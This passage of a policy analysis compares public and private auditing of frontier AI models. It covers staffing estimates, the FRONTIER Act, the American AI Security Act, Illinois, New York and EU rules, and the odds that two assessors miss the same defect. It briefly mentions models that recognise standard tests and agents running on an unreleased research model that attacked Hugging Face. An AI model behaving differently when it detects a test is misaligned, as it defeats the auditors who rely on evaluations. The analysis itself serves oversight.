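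The recommended division need not be permanent. In several of the industries, public bodies learned from years of access to companies, wrote clearer guidelines and then let private auditors take over some of the work. This suggests that the state should do the hardest AI tests now, while no standard methods exist for them, and could hand some of them to private auditors later.

### How many people a public body would need

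Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU may need hundreds of auditing staff. They counted the staff who work on audits at American regulators and scaled the numbers to a generative AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue, its approximate size in the US in 2024. Aviation's 1,800 staff scaled to 600 to 900, and the 1,200 for medical devices scaled to 100 to 200. For accounting, where private firms do the audits, the scaled figure was below 30.

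They call these estimates rough and note that an industry's size may not match its demand for audits. If AI revenue quadrupled, the estimated number of staff would also quadruple, even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

An estimate based on workload avoids this problem. Stein and colleagues expect testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Suppose six developers each submit a new model every two months, and each review lasts 30 days and covers four threats. About three reviews would be under way at any time, occupying up to 3 × 4 × 12 = 144 people. If each review lasted 60 days, they would occupy up to 288. These figures exclude lawyers, managers and anyone who inspects the companies' records.

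| Public body | Approximate resources | Legal power over developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff and about $80 million a year | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, many of them on other work | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can impose fines |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | $10 million a year | None |

If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the American centre's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In six months, METR, a private non-profit, secured pledges worth about seven times that budget. The British institute is much closer to the scale that Stein and colleagues have in mind.

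### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues propose that private firms and non-profits do the auditing, supervised by a body like the PCAOB, which oversees American company auditors. They argue that society should not depend entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility.

The American centre's troubles support the case for moving evaluations out of government. UK AISI is a counterexample, since it has produced the best public evidence on frontier models' cyber capabilities. A government can evidently hire good evaluators if it pays for them. Private evaluators are also scarce and recruit from the same small group of specialists, so moving the work out of government does not create more specialists.

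One argument for private auditors is that they can change their methods without waiting for a new law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July, would license "independent verification organisations" to assess the largest developers. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for doing this instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. But a legislature can also set a broad goal and let a public agency update the tests, because the flexibility comes from leaving details out of the statute.

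Some supporters of private auditing worry that a government with the power to decide which models may be released could favour friendly companies or punish critics. Spreading the work among several private auditors makes this harder, but a government that licenses auditors can still threaten to revoke the licences of those whose findings it dislikes.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, wants licensed verifiers to compete and to be held accountable for real-world outcomes. The government would revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. Judging verifiers by outcomes works well for frequent failures but poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a developer with a good verifier has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a developer with a bad one has a 2% chance. If each verifier has three clients for five years, the good one has an 86% chance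 of a clean record (0.99^15) and the bad one a 74% chance (0.98^15). Both would usually have clean records, so the government would have to judge verifiers mainly by re-checking their work.

Competition also brings back the problem of lenient auditors if developers choose their own. A body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) could avoid this. FINRA is a private organisation that American brokers fund and the SEC supervises. It examines the brokers itself, so a broker can't choose a more lenient examiner. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body for frontier models. The industry as a whole would still have some influence over its examiner, even if no single company did.

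Where the law does not require audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments demand them when buying AI for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to buy only from frontier companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. Either measure would give developers a commercial reason to get a credible audit. Neither would work as well for a model that a company uses only for its own research, because the model has no customers who could refuse to buy it.

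### Mandatory review before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks private evaluators can help developers but cannot replace government reviews, because they lack the capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 10 November 2026, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before their first release and again after major changes. The NSA would test whether the models could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

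Security clearances matter most for tests that use classified information. An evaluator who does not know how a foreign military protects its networks cannot judge how much a model would help someone attack them. The state could clear selected private evaluators for this work, but it would still decide who sees the information.

Governments face limits on capacity too. The NSA has far more money and staff than the Commerce Department's AI centre, but it specialises in intelligence and computer security, so it would need help from other agencies to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work. If it found that a model was very good at hacking, it might be tempted to use the model before making it safer.

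The bill gives the government 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before release, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an overworked agency didn't finish its review.

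*Check Before Launch*, from the centrist American think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory review because it is more predictable. If the government intervenes only when a model alarms it, companies cannot plan and may suspect favouritism. A fixed process that applies to every frontier developer would be fairer. However, it would delay releases, including those of safe models. For a company that updates its main product every six weeks, a 30-day review would take up about 70% of each cycle, although the company could work on the next version in the meantime.

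A review before release can also come too late. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule triggered by release would not have required a review. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because its assessments would also cover models that the largest developers use internally.

President Trump's order of 2 June, by contrast, explicitly rules out using its voluntary framework for mandatory licensing. MeriTalk reports that the framework provides for access to a model up to 30 days before its developer shares it with other trusted partners.

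### Capture and findings without consequences

Some critics think the choice between private and public assessors matters less than what happens after the assessment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

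A CDT paper that she co-wrote also warns of capture and "regulatory moats", which are rules that protect large companies because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. For example, an audit that cost $5 million would take 0.1% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $5 billion, but 10% from one that earns $50 million.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by exempting smaller companies. Its annual compliance audits would apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. Licensed verification would apply only above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. Established auditors could still be shielded from competition, since a new evaluator would have to persuade the government of its independence and methods before it could compete with them for that work.

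CDT also objects that industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm from a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not meet that definition. A separate law could address such harms, but auditors working under the FRONTIER Act would have no duty to look for them.

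### What laws and bills choose

The United States has a voluntary federal accord, several state laws and competing bills in Congress. The EU has binding duties and a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. The table gives the status of each in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who assesses | Who chooses the assessor | Power over the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator | The company | None |
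| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | An independent third party | The developer | No approval before release |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | No required audit | Not applicable | Fines, but no approval before release |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | A qualified external evaluator | The developer | The Commission can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act |
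| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee, under revision | A third-party auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | The developer | Emergency orders if a catastrophe is imminent |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in two House committees | The NSA | Congress, by naming the agency | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

Every measure in the table that provides for a private assessor lets the developer choose the assessor, even though assigning auditors was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. The measures rely more on rules about who is eligible, what the assessor may see and what it must report.

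The White House Accord has few such rules. National Law Review points out that the accord does not set qualifications or standards of independence for the outside auditors, or require companies to publish the results. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies under audit will have a large part in deciding what a good audit is.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to check them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is plain from the accord's text. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

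Illinois went further in July. MINT Research reports that, from 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, endorsed the bill. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies the audit requirement as the main difference from the otherwise similar laws in California and New York. New York's RAISE Act instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it creates a state office to oversee them.

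California legislators proposed two other designs in 2025. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI, and its original version gave certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also make lenient certifiers more attractive to them. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register alone would not show whether the auditors are competent.

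The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific about competence. Developers who sign it agree to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security. Developers can do without them if the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic given how few evaluators exist, but it lets developers skip outside testing when independent expertise is hardest to find.

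### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt to combine private assessment with state power. It would require large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Neither the developer nor the third party could have a financial interest in the other, and the third party's payment could not depend on the results.

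The very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate:

1. The verifier gets timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and its report describes any important limits on that access.
2. At least every six months it sends the report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
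3. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix the problems. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is good enough.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Officials can see the full version and challenge redactions that they consider too broad.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

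These terms would solve several problems with OpenAI's voluntary agreements, especially the company's control over access. Other problems would remain.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that two verifiers both value a model's benefits at $5 billion and the damage from an accident at $100 billion. One puts the chance of the accident at 1%, for an expected loss of $1 billion, and approves the safeguards. The other puts it at 10%, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and rejects them. No available test could show which estimate is right. Even if the verifiers agreed on the odds, they would still have to decide how much risk of mass death to accept in exchange for economic benefits. That is a political question, and an elected government has a better claim to answer it than a private firm.

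The bill also gives the government few ways to respond to a serious problem that is not yet an emergency. A developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to report or misleading the government, but the bill lists no fine for leaving a known weakness unrepaired. The Commerce Department could write rules on when repairs are mandatory. Fathom, which otherwise supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

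Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. But a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer then failed to make. A cautious verifier might therefore list every weakness it could think of, which could make the important ones harder to notice.

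The government office that runs the system might lack the money and expertise it needs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates a new Under Secretary of Commerce in a single line among its definitions. The official would have 180 days to write most of the rules, without a dedicated budget or special authority to hire experts. An earlier draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress could still provide money separately, but if nobody in the office is qualified to judge verifiers, a licence would be weak evidence that a verifier is competent.

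In September, the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been rewriting it and may continue without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new ones. Democrats will control both chambers in January. Bills that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so supporters of either federal bill would have to reintroduce it.

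The rewriting also matters for Illinois. Trahan's office told Saxena that the July version would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, possibly before the first Illinois audit. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules.

### When a second assessor helps

Many of these arrangements have a private auditor and a public body check the same model. Suppose that each of them misses a given defect 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is

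0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

or 9%. If they use the same methods and data, the second may miss exactly what the first missed, and the chance stays at 30%. In general, when each assessor misses a share *m* of defects and ρ is the correlation between their errors,

*P*(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the two assessors would both miss the same 19.5% of defects. This share would be 9% if their errors were independent and 30% if their errors were identical.

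AI assessors can make the same errors for many reasons, even if they have different employers. They may use the same public benchmarks and testing software, read the same selection of records from the developer, or rely on the same AI model to analyse those records. A model that recognises a standard test when an auditor runs it will probably also recognise it when a government does.

Assessors who miss different kinds of defects can together miss fewer than 9% of defects. If a private evaluator misses only defects that show up in internal records, and a regulator with legal access to those records misses only defects in the model's behaviour, together they will miss nothing. Finding what the private evaluator misses is a better reason to involve the state than repeating the evaluator's tests.

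Re-checking only a sample saves money but directly catches far fewer defects. If the public body re-checks a random 20% of the auditor's work and its errors are independent of the auditor's, it will examine about 6 of the 30 defects the auditor missed and find about 4 of them. Most of the benefit has to come from auditors working more carefully because they know someone may check their work.

A second assessor also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a problem in 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent, 19% of safe models will get at least one unfavourable report (1 − 0.9²). A regulator that blocks a release whenever either assessor objects will catch more dangerous models than it would with one assessor, but delay nearly twice as many safe ones. If it blocks a release only when both object, it will delay 1% of safe models but release any dangerous model that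 either assessor misses. That would be 51% of dangerous models if each assessor independently misses 30%.
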